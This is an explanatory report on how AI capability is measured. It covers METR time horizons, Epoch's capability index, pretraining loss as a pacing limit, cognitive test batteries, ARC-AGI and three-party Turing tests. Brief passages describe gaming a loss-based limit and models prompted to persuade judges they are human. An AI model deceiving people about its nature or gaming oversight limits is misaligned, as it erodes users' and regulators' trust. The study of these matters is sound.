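The curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 systems on 228 METR tasks. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller achievement than moving from a 30-minute to a 5-hour horizon, although both are tenfold increases.

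### How much depends on the human times

When several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times and ignores anyone who failed. If three people take 1, 2 and 4 hours, and a fourth gives up after 6, the geometric mean of the successful times is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or 2 hours. The ordinary average would be 2.3 hours. Counting the failure as a 6-hour attempt would raise the geometric mean to 2.6 hours, which is probably still too low because the fourth person hadn't finished.

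METR drops failed human attempts because people often fail for reasons unrelated to a task's difficulty. This is defensible, but it makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. The reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including failed attempts lengthens the horizons by 28–47%. METR (2026) found that several other reasonable choices would shorten them.

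| Change to the method | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Count failed human attempts | Horizons 28–47% longer | ErnestScribbler |
| Use the ordinary average of human times | Average task times about 25% longer | METR |
| Correct for random errors in task lengths | Horizons of the strongest systems perhaps 30% shorter (anywhere from 0 to 60%) | METR |
| Fit a differently shaped curve | Recent systems' horizons up to 35% shorter | METR |
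| Leave out publicly available tasks | Claude Opus 4.6's horizon 40% shorter | METR |

Better results can also shorten the fitted time horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the real results, Opus 4.6 failed some very easy tasks. A steep curve would make those failures almost impossible, so the fitted curve is flatter and falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the failures allows a steeper curve, which shortens the horizon.

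The growth rate is less sensitive to errors in METR's estimates of human working time than the horizons themselves are. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles, but the time it takes for horizons to double stays the same. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Doubling times are more sensitive to which tasks METR includes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

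A contract that triggers a payment at "a 5-hour horizon" would leave the parties arguing about how to calculate averages and treat failed attempts. A threshold based on how fast horizons grow depends less on those choices, provided the tasks stay the same.

### When the tasks run out

METR estimates its confidence intervals by bootstrapping. It repeatedly samples its task families, tasks and attempts at random, allowing repeats, and refits the curve each time. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

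| System | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, original 170 tasks | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 228 tasks | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h |

One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR, could not say whether the true figure for Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The larger task set narrowed the interval, but it soon widened again for stronger systems. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the wide interval for Opus 4.6 to saturation, which occurs when systems score too high on a test for it to distinguish between them. To find the task length at which a system's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs many tasks that the system usually fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours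 or more, and none takes over 30 hours. METR has timed people on just 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR can still conclude that the model's horizon is at least one working day on tasks of this kind, because the whole interval lies above eight hours, but it can't rule out a horizon of 40 hours.

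Saturation affects other test sets too. *Think Fast* is a project that measures what models can do without writing out their reasoning. Its median prediction was that horizons for such work could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nearly saturated the project's tasks, and could only place the model's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour.

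METR updated its method in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the changes, based on a report in *MIT Technology Review*. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones that require judgement. Some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models did worse on judgement than on coding. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

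This gap matters for thresholds on automated AI research, because choosing what to investigate is part of a researcher's job. Longer coding tasks alone would have let the test measure more capable systems, but would not have revealed the gap. A person has to judge the results of open-ended tasks, though, and may judge them inconsistently.

### What a horizon says about delegating work

A system with a 4-hour horizon fails half the time on four-hour tasks, so an employer can't hand over every task up to that length. Whether the system is worth using for four-hour tasks depends on how quickly someone can catch the failures. Suppose an engineer spends 30 minutes checking each result and, if it is wrong, does the whole task herself in four hours. Delegating takes her 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 hours on average, which saves her 1.5 hours. If checking takes three hours, delegating takes her 5 hours on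 average, longer than doing the task herself. For some tasks where mistakes are serious and hard to spot, the METR author puts the required success rate at 98% or more.

Trying a failed task again may not help either. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. An employer would need to know which tasks fall into which group, and can't tell that from the horizon.

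The human times are also for people new to the project. In *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, Lewis (2026) notes that METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than outside contractors on tasks taken from METR's code. A task that counts as four hours might therefore take the person who normally does it only 24 minutes.

Horizons vary between kinds of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen. They are also shorter for messy work with unclear goals. METR also found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program runs checks.

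*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of 80% horizons with data from real work inside OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap may come from Naam's method, which converts combined benchmark scores into horizons instead of measuring them directly. But even if the true gap is a third of that size, the benchmark would badly mislead an employer who relied on it.

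Someone who needs near-perfect work might ask for a 99% horizon instead, which current task sets can't provide. The curve gives a number, but that number depends almost entirely on the steepness *b*. All three systems below have a 50% horizon of 4 hours.

| Steepness *b* | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 33 minutes | 20 seconds |
| 1 | 1 hour | 2.4 minutes |
| 1.5 | 1 hour 35 minutes | 11 minutes |

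To measure the 99% horizon directly, METR would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tasks in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a perfect run would be decent evidence that the true failure rate is below 1%. METR's set has only 228 tasks, spread over lengths from one second to more than 20 hours. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them were broken, no system could score above 98%, and every system's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

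### Combining many tests into one score

Timing people is expensive, and most benchmarks have no human times. Item response theory, a statistical model that examiners use for human tests, puts test difficulty and test-taker ability on one scale using only the results. The research organisation Epoch AI uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which, as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains, combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. The formula is

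score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, meaning how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose two models take two tests, except that Model B skips Test 1.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 12% |
| Model B | not tested | 50% |

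Assume for now that *a* is 1 for both tests. Model A scores 50% on Test 1, so its capability equals that test's difficulty, and we can set both to 0. Model A scores 12% on Test 2, which puts it 2 units below that test's difficulty, since 1/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.12, so Test 2 has difficulty 2. Model B scores 50% on Test 2, so its capability is also 2, and the formula predicts that it would score 88% on Test 1.

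If Test 2 discriminates twice as sharply (*a* = 2), a score of 12% puts Model A only 1 unit below it. Model B is then 1 unit ahead, and its predicted score on Test 1 is 73%. Three scores aren't enough to determine *a*. With many models and overlapping tests, software can estimate the capabilities, difficulties and discriminations together.

The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes rescaling related indices to match the ECI, so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. If Models A and B had those scores in the first version of the example, each unit would be worth 10 points. Model B's score would be 15% higher than Model A's, but that wouldn't mean it was 15% more capable.

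An ECI score also comes with an interval. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, so a model scoring 156 would not be clearly better. According to Lewis, the index uses about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and a typical model has been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks.

No ECI score corresponds to the level of a junior software engineer, because two models with equal scores can differ in how well they code and read images. The employer could use the index as a quick first check, though. If every system that has passed the 200-task test scored above 150, a new system at 120 probably isn't worth testing yet, unless it specialises in code.

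Anthropic has an internal version of the ECI, called the AECI. METR used it to estimate that the company's progress has sped up by a factor of 1.9 since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). According to *Epoch AI*, an online reference page about the organisation, Anthropic added hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own, to Epoch's public data. Few results connect the two sets, so a score of 150 on the AECI doesn't mean the same thing as 150 on the ECI. Outsiders also can't recalculate AECI scores, because they can't see all the tests.

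### Do the units mean anything?

Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units like the degrees on a thermometer. An ECI rise from 130 to 140, for example, may not be the same amount of improvement as a rise from 140 to 150.

What a test measures can differ from what people care about. If one person gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths. But we could conclude that they are 50% better only if the scores tracked mathematical ability almost perfectly, which no test's scores do. The ECI's units depend on which curve is fitted to the data, and Lewis notes that a nearly straight line fits about as well as the usual S-shape.

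Each extra hour of time horizon need not be an equal step in capability, even though hours are equal units of time. In the figures Lewis uses, Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the 426-minute gain between these two versions would be a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress, which few people would accept. Lewis suspects that the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, so steady improvement in AI would produce exponentially growing horizons.

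The objection matters most for claims that progress is speeding up. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures, including the ECI and METR's horizons, at about the time in 2024 when companies began releasing models trained to reason at length. Lewis notes that researchers were also introducing many new reasoning benchmarks then, and that these had about 1.5 times the average discrimination of older ones. METR's tasks change in a similar way, from very short tasks to longer ones with several steps. These changes in the tests might have produced the same artificial acceleration in both measures. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, and a real acceleration would also fit it.

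The objection mostly doesn't affect the order of the models, because a model that scores higher is probably better if the test is reasonably valid. People can also roughly compare large gaps. Lewis gives the example of democracy, which has no natural unit, although the gap between the United States and North Korea is clearly larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States.

For most thresholds, an evaluator only needs scores that put systems in the right order, because the evaluator is checking whether a system is above a mark, not how far above it is. Early-warning marks require a little more, because a company has to predict when scores will reach the real threshold. It can make that prediction in the index's own units if past scores followed a steady trend and the tests stay the same.

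Anthropic's threshold is a doubled rate of progress. If the company measures this with an index, each point must represent the same amount of improvement. Suppose an index rises 10 points one year and 20 the next. If each point in the second year represents half as much improvement as a point in the first, progress hasn't sped up. Lewis recommends using concrete indicators where possible. For cyber risk, these might include real incidents and insurance premiums. For AI in general, economic effects are perhaps the least bad summary. These indicators may arrive too late to inform a decision before release.

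### Why training loss is not a substitute

Pretraining loss seems to avoid many of these problems. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Measuring it doesn't require timing human experts, and it has stayed useful for longer than most benchmarks. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures since GPT-3.5 and proposed that companies agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

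*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) shows that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Equal drops in loss don't necessarily mean equal gains in capability, so this doesn't show that capability has grown seven times faster.

Anthropic's chief science officer responded in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But loss misses the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), on the Japanese site oaoage, reproduces Kaplan's evidence. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140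 on the AECI. The mismatch is even clearer for OpenAI's models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, yet o3 scores 12 points higher. Lewis's objection doesn't weaken this evidence much, because the evidence depends on which model is better, not on the size of a point. A company that relied on loss alone would have put GPT-4o and o1 at the same level and ranked GPT-4.5 above o3.

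Loss also makes a poor shared limit because each company measures it on its own code, so companies can compare the slopes of their curves but not the values. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a company could game such a limit, for example with a very capable model that never uses the letter Z and so predicts ordinary text badly. They still support a limit on loss as one measure among several. A limit on loss alone could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where, as Kaplan's evidence shows, capability can rise while loss barely changes.

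## Cognitive test batteries

Two systems with the same ECI score can have quite different strengths. A cognitive test battery is a set of tests, each aimed at one mental ability, that produces a profile with a separate score for each ability.

Most modern batteries for people follow the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) model. It grew out of factor analysis, a method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. For example, people who can repeat long lists of digits can usually repeat long lists of words too, but may be no better than others at rotating shapes in their heads. Psychologists infer that the digit and word tests draw on a shared ability, short-term memory.

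*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that the model has three levels. The bottom level contains over 80 narrow abilities, and the middle level contains broad abilities, such as short-term memory and reasoning about new problems. General intelligence, or *g*, is at the top because people who are strong in one broad ability tend to be strong in the others.

### A score out of 100

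*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It adapts ten domains from the CHC model, leaves out physical abilities such as touch and movement, and gives each domain 10 points.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
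| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability with dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
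| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms match | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain divides into smaller abilities with their own pass marks. In science, a system earns one point for each subject it has mastered out of physics, chemistry and biology, up to a maximum of two. Mastery means the top grade in Advanced Placement exams, which American school pupils take for university credit. Common sense is also worth 2 points, with no partial credit, and the system must exceed 85% on a benchmark about everyday physics and 80% on one about everyday morality to earn them. A system that improves from 84% to 86% on the physics benchmark could therefore go from 0 points to 2.

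Hendrycks and colleagues treat most benchmark results as necessary but not sufficient, because a system can do well on a dataset without mastering the task it is meant to test. They expect people to grade systems by hand with the best tests available at the time, so two competent graders could give the same system different total scores.

Hendrycks and colleagues also warn about "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength in one area to hide a weakness in another. For example, a model that can't store new memories can reread a very long record of its work every time, and one that makes up facts can search the web. These workarounds can raise performance on many jobs, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect rereading to fail when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience.

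### Average or minimum

GPT-5's total of 57 includes a zero for storing memories. Whether strengths elsewhere should make up for such a gap depends on the decision being made. In an invented example, an employer tests two systems for the junior engineer's job and sets the pass mark at 70.

| Ability | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Programming knowledge | 98 | 74 |
| Reasoning | 95 | 72 |
| Reading and writing | 97 | 75 |
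| Planning | 90 | 71 |
| Remembering earlier work | 20 | 73 |
| **Average** | **80** | **73** |
| **Minimum** | **20** | **71** |

System A passes by its average and fails by its minimum, while System B passes both ways.

Whether to use the average or the minimum depends on the job. Suppose each score is the chance that the ability holds up during a task, and the abilities fail independently. On a task that needs everything except memory, System A then succeeds 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.90 = 81% of the time, and System B only 28%. On a task that needs all five abilities, System A falls to 16% and System B to 21%. The average is more useful to an employer who can give System A isolated bugs and leave long projects to people. The minimum matters more if one system has to do the whole job, although System B passes on every ability and would still fail most tasks that need all five.

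*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the Hendrycks score because a simple average lets exceptional performance in one domain hide a complete lack of ability in another. Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede this. They write that a system with a total score of 90 but zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

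If a system must reach a minimum score in every domain, measurement error can make a capable system fail. Suppose the pass mark is 70, a system's true level is 75 in all ten domains, and each measurement has a typical random error of 5 points. The system has about an 84% chance of passing any one domain, but only a 0.84¹⁰, or about 18%, chance of passing all ten. Splitting a domain in two makes a wrongful failure more likely. If scores are averaged instead, the split doubles the weight of that kind of ability. An evaluator who uses a minimum therefore needs precise tests or a margin that allows scores slightly below the pass mark.

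Neither rule is safe to use for dangerous abilities. A system that can't recognise a tune or remember yesterday's conversation could still help someone make a weapon. The evaluator should look only at the abilities needed to cause the harm.

### Comparing the profile with people

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier efforts, including the Hendrycks definition, for lacking robust comparisons with people in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a total score of 100 represents someone who has mastered every domain, which is more than a university degree implies. A typical graduate would presumably score below 100, so GPT-5's score of 57 does not mean that it was 57% of the way to matching a graduate.

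The framework by Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind has ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Speed is not among the ten because it depends partly on hardware, but Burnell and colleagues still recommend measuring it.

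One procedure for comparing an AI system with people has three stages. The system first takes a wide range of private, independently checked tasks for each cognitive faculty. A large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education then does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the evaluator works out what percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty. If it outscores 620 out of 1,000 people on reasoning and 310 on learning, it is at the 62nd percentile for reasoning and the 31st for learning.

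Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half of the human sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but few people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, about 0.1% of people (1 in 2¹⁰) would be. If scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, about 9% (1 in 11) would be. So a system could be as capable as most people overall and still fail this standard. Burnell and colleagues also discuss the 99th percentile on all ten, which almost no person would reach.

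Tools complicate the comparison further. A system that can search the web during a test of historical knowledge is demonstrating search ability rather than knowledge. Burnell and colleagues propose testing whole systems, including their built-in tools, and giving people the same tools, but they accept that the decision about tools has to be made separately for each test.

The larger obstacle is that many of the tests don't exist. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and the profiles they published describe hypothetical systems. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public contest to build the missing tests.

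### Rating what each task demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, start from the tasks instead of a human sample. They wrote 18 scales for rating what a question demands. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long the task is. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more, with a description and three examples for every level. For example, a puzzle might require the solver to say where Sally will look for her marble after Anne moves it while Sally is away. That puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with numbers. A further measure is the chance that a random guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

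GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on the scales. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample of the questions and then worked towards a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

The researchers then ran 15 models on the questions. To measure one ability, they kept only the questions that demanded no higher a level of any other ability, grouped them by their level on that ability's scale, and fitted a curve to each model's success rates. A model's ability score is the level at which it succeeds half the time, much as METR's horizon is the task length at which it does. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and answered 62% of the selected questions correctly. Adding many copies of the hardest questions would push that average below 40%, but the ability score would stay at 4.3. *Tracking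 AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* points out that, unlike an ECI score, the ability score also stays the same when other models are added to the comparison.

An employer could use such a profile to find out why a system fails. Suppose fixing a bug requires level 3 in logic, level 3 in computer science and, because the fault is one line in a huge file, level 4 in attention. A system with levels of 5, 5 and 3 in these abilities will probably fail because its attention is too weak, so improving its logic won't help.

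Zhou and colleagues tested how well the scales predict performance by training a small statistical program for each model to predict from the ratings whether the model would answer a question correctly. They measured how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question that the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would achieve 50%.

| Questions to predict | Correct ordering, average across models |
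|---|---|
| From tasks used in training | 84% |
| From new tasks | 81% |
| From new benchmarks | 75% |

A language model that Zhou and colleagues trained on the full text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but fell to 79% on new ones. The probabilities from the ratings were also off by only about 4 percentage points on average, even for new benchmarks.

Microsoft's article *ADeLe* describes the method's result as about 88% accuracy on new tasks. In the 2025 preprint, 88% is the ordering figure for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which measures how often the program ranks a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong, not the share of predictions that are right. An ordering figure of 75% is useful for deciding which jobs to give a system first, but it is weak evidence for a threshold, since one time in four the program ranks the question that the model gets wrong higher.

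The questions are also limited. They are all text, only about 300 were suitable for measuring social reasoning, and few were hard enough to challenge the strongest models even in early 2025. Scores above 5 come from extending the fitted curve beyond the data.

### ARC-AGI and learning something new

The AI researcher François Chollet designed ARC-AGI to measure how well a system handles problems it has never seen. In the first version, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be to cut out whatever is inside the largest rectangle. The puzzles rely only on basic ideas such as objects, small numbers and simple shapes, so that learned facts give no advantage. ARC-AGI-2 keeps this format but uses harder rules, as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains.

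ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of 135 small games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, describes a panel of 458 members of the public in San Francisco. They had one attempt at each game and received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. ARC Prize calls the set 100% solvable by humans because at least two people beat each game, but this doesn't mean that a typical person can solve all of it. On the 25 public games, people won 145 of 342 attempts (42%), and only 2 of the 14 people who tried one of the games beat it.

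The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among players who completed it. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's count, but found that this rewarded luck. A model now scores 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the baseline, which is far better than most of the panel did.

The models improved very quickly. In 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI, using nearly $5,000 of computing per task. In spring 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores below 1% for both models on ARC-AGI-3. By July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30%. ARC Prize's results page shows the results as of November.

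| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |

The best models now score close to the maximum on all three versions. A company that had used the spring scores to set an early-warning threshold, assuming steady growth, would have missed the change.

The software around the model made a large difference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in September with standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that also preserves its hidden reasoning between turns. GPT-6.2 also used an adapter when it scored 100%, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. The standard software treats all companies alike, but the adapter is arguably closer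 to the human test, since human players kept their memories between moves. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

ARC Prize doesn't call this AGI, because the games are small and have fixed rules and definite goals. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, agrees and expects many problems with open-ended work. He also co-authored the Hendrycks definition, in which such puzzles belong to only one of ten domains. ARC Prize also looks for tasks that people can do and current models can't. A low score on a new version therefore exaggerates the overall gap between models and people, and a high score shows only that this particular gap has closed.

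### Do human tests work on machines?

Psychologists can learn a lot about a person from a short test because human abilities correlate. Someone with an excellent vocabulary is probably also better than average at reasoning, so a vocabulary test gives some evidence about reasoning too. A language model can have an excellent vocabulary because it was trained on much of the text on the internet. If its abilities don't correlate as human abilities do, the same score supports fewer conclusions.

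Computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a broader version of this objection in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Human tests rely on the assumption that the test-taker can't memorise enormous amounts of text or exploit accidental patterns in the questions. Mitchell's group gave people and three reasoning models, including o3, simplified ARC puzzles and asked for the rule as well as the answer. When their answers were correct, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. In the models' other correct answers, the stated rule was wrong or fitted the examples without capturing the intended idea. Evaluators need control experiments to rule out such shortcuts.

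Some categories of human cognition may not suit machines. Zhou and colleagues consider "working memory" and "processing speed" uninformative for AI systems, yet working memory and speed account for 20 of the 100 points in the Hendrycks score.

AI may have a general factor of its own. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, in which the capabilities of many AI systems were highly correlated with the computing power used in training. Models trained with more computing power tend to be better at most things, which is enough to produce a general factor. Zhou and colleagues add that the factors researchers extract from groups of models have changed within months as new models appeared. Human samples are much more stable.

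Even a perfect correlation between abilities across models would not mean that their profiles resemble human ones. Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 in mathematics and 1, 2 and 3 in memory. The correlation is 1, yet the best model has almost no memory. For a human test to transfer to models, a given mathematics score would have to imply roughly the same memory score in a model as in a person, and GPT-5's scores of 10 in mathematics and 0 in memory show that it doesn't.

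Defenders of the batteries can accept all this. If a machine can be strong in one ability and weak in another, that is a reason to test all ten instead of inferring nine from one, and a full profile doesn't need the abilities to correlate. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that psychologists fixed the list of domains in advance, so nobody can quietly narrow it to suit a favoured system. Burnell and colleagues say their framework concerns what a system can do, whatever the mechanism, and call it a starting point that will need new categories for abilities people lack.

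This reply is a good argument against using one human test to measure general intelligence. It is less convincing when a system passes the whole battery, because each test could still measure something different in a machine than in a person. A failure is easier to interpret. If a well-run test shows that a system can't learn from experience, the system doesn't match the range of human abilities, regardless of how its other abilities are related. The weakness's effect on a particular job is less certain because, as Burnell and colleagues acknowledge, researchers still have to establish how each faculty relates to real-world performance.

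## Blind judging of conversations and finished work

A conversation or a legal memo has no right answer that a program can check, so someone has to judge it. Blind judging hides the source, because judges who know that a machine produced something may mark it up or down for that reason alone. Judges either guess which of two parties is human or say which of two pieces of work is better.

### Turing's game

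The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the first famous test of this kind in 1950, basing it on a parlour game. In the game, a man and a woman answer an interrogator's written questions from out of sight. The man pretends to be the woman, and the interrogator has to work out which is which. Turing replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

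In that version, the pass mark depends on how well the man pretends. If he fools interrogators in 40% of games, the machine also has to fool them in 40%. In most later versions, a machine and a person both claim to be human. If judges can't tell them apart, they should pick the machine as the human about 50% of the time.

Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this prediction was separate from the criterion for passing. A machine that fools 30% of interrogators fulfils the prediction even though most of them identify it.

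In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test because it had convinced 33% of the judges that it was human. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil disagreed and published a transcript of his own chat with it, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

### Jones and Bergen's three-party test

Some researchers use a simpler game in which the judge talks to one party and says whether it is human. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) ran this version and found that GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of games with its best prompt. Real people passed in only 66% of games, because judges often took them for machines, but they were still more convincing than GPT-4.

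A three-party game avoids this problem because the judge talks to a person and a machine at once and has to pick the human. The best-known study of this kind is *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), which first appeared in 2025 and then in a journal in May 2026, with a longer replication added. The participants were 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person played four rounds as the judge and four as the human witness. Judges typed to both witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes, and the median game had eight messages.

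The researchers gave some models a basic prompt that explained the game, supplied recent news and included an instruction to convince the judge they were human. A longer "persona" prompt added instructions to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human.

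| System | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges usually spotted ELIZA, so they weren't guessing. They couldn't reliably spot GPT-4.5 or Llama with the persona prompt, although failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. With the basic prompt, judges mistook each of these two models for the human in more than 30% of games, the rate in Turing's prediction, but in fewer than half.

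The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score, so an evaluator who had tried only the basic prompt would have badly underestimated the model. Jones and Bergen argue that using a persona prompt doesn't invalidate the pass, because every AI system needs some kind of instructions.

Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about feelings, opinions, humour or experiences in 50%, but tested the witnesses' knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their choices, they most often mentioned the style of the language (27%) or how the conversation flowed (23%), and many cited a gut feeling.

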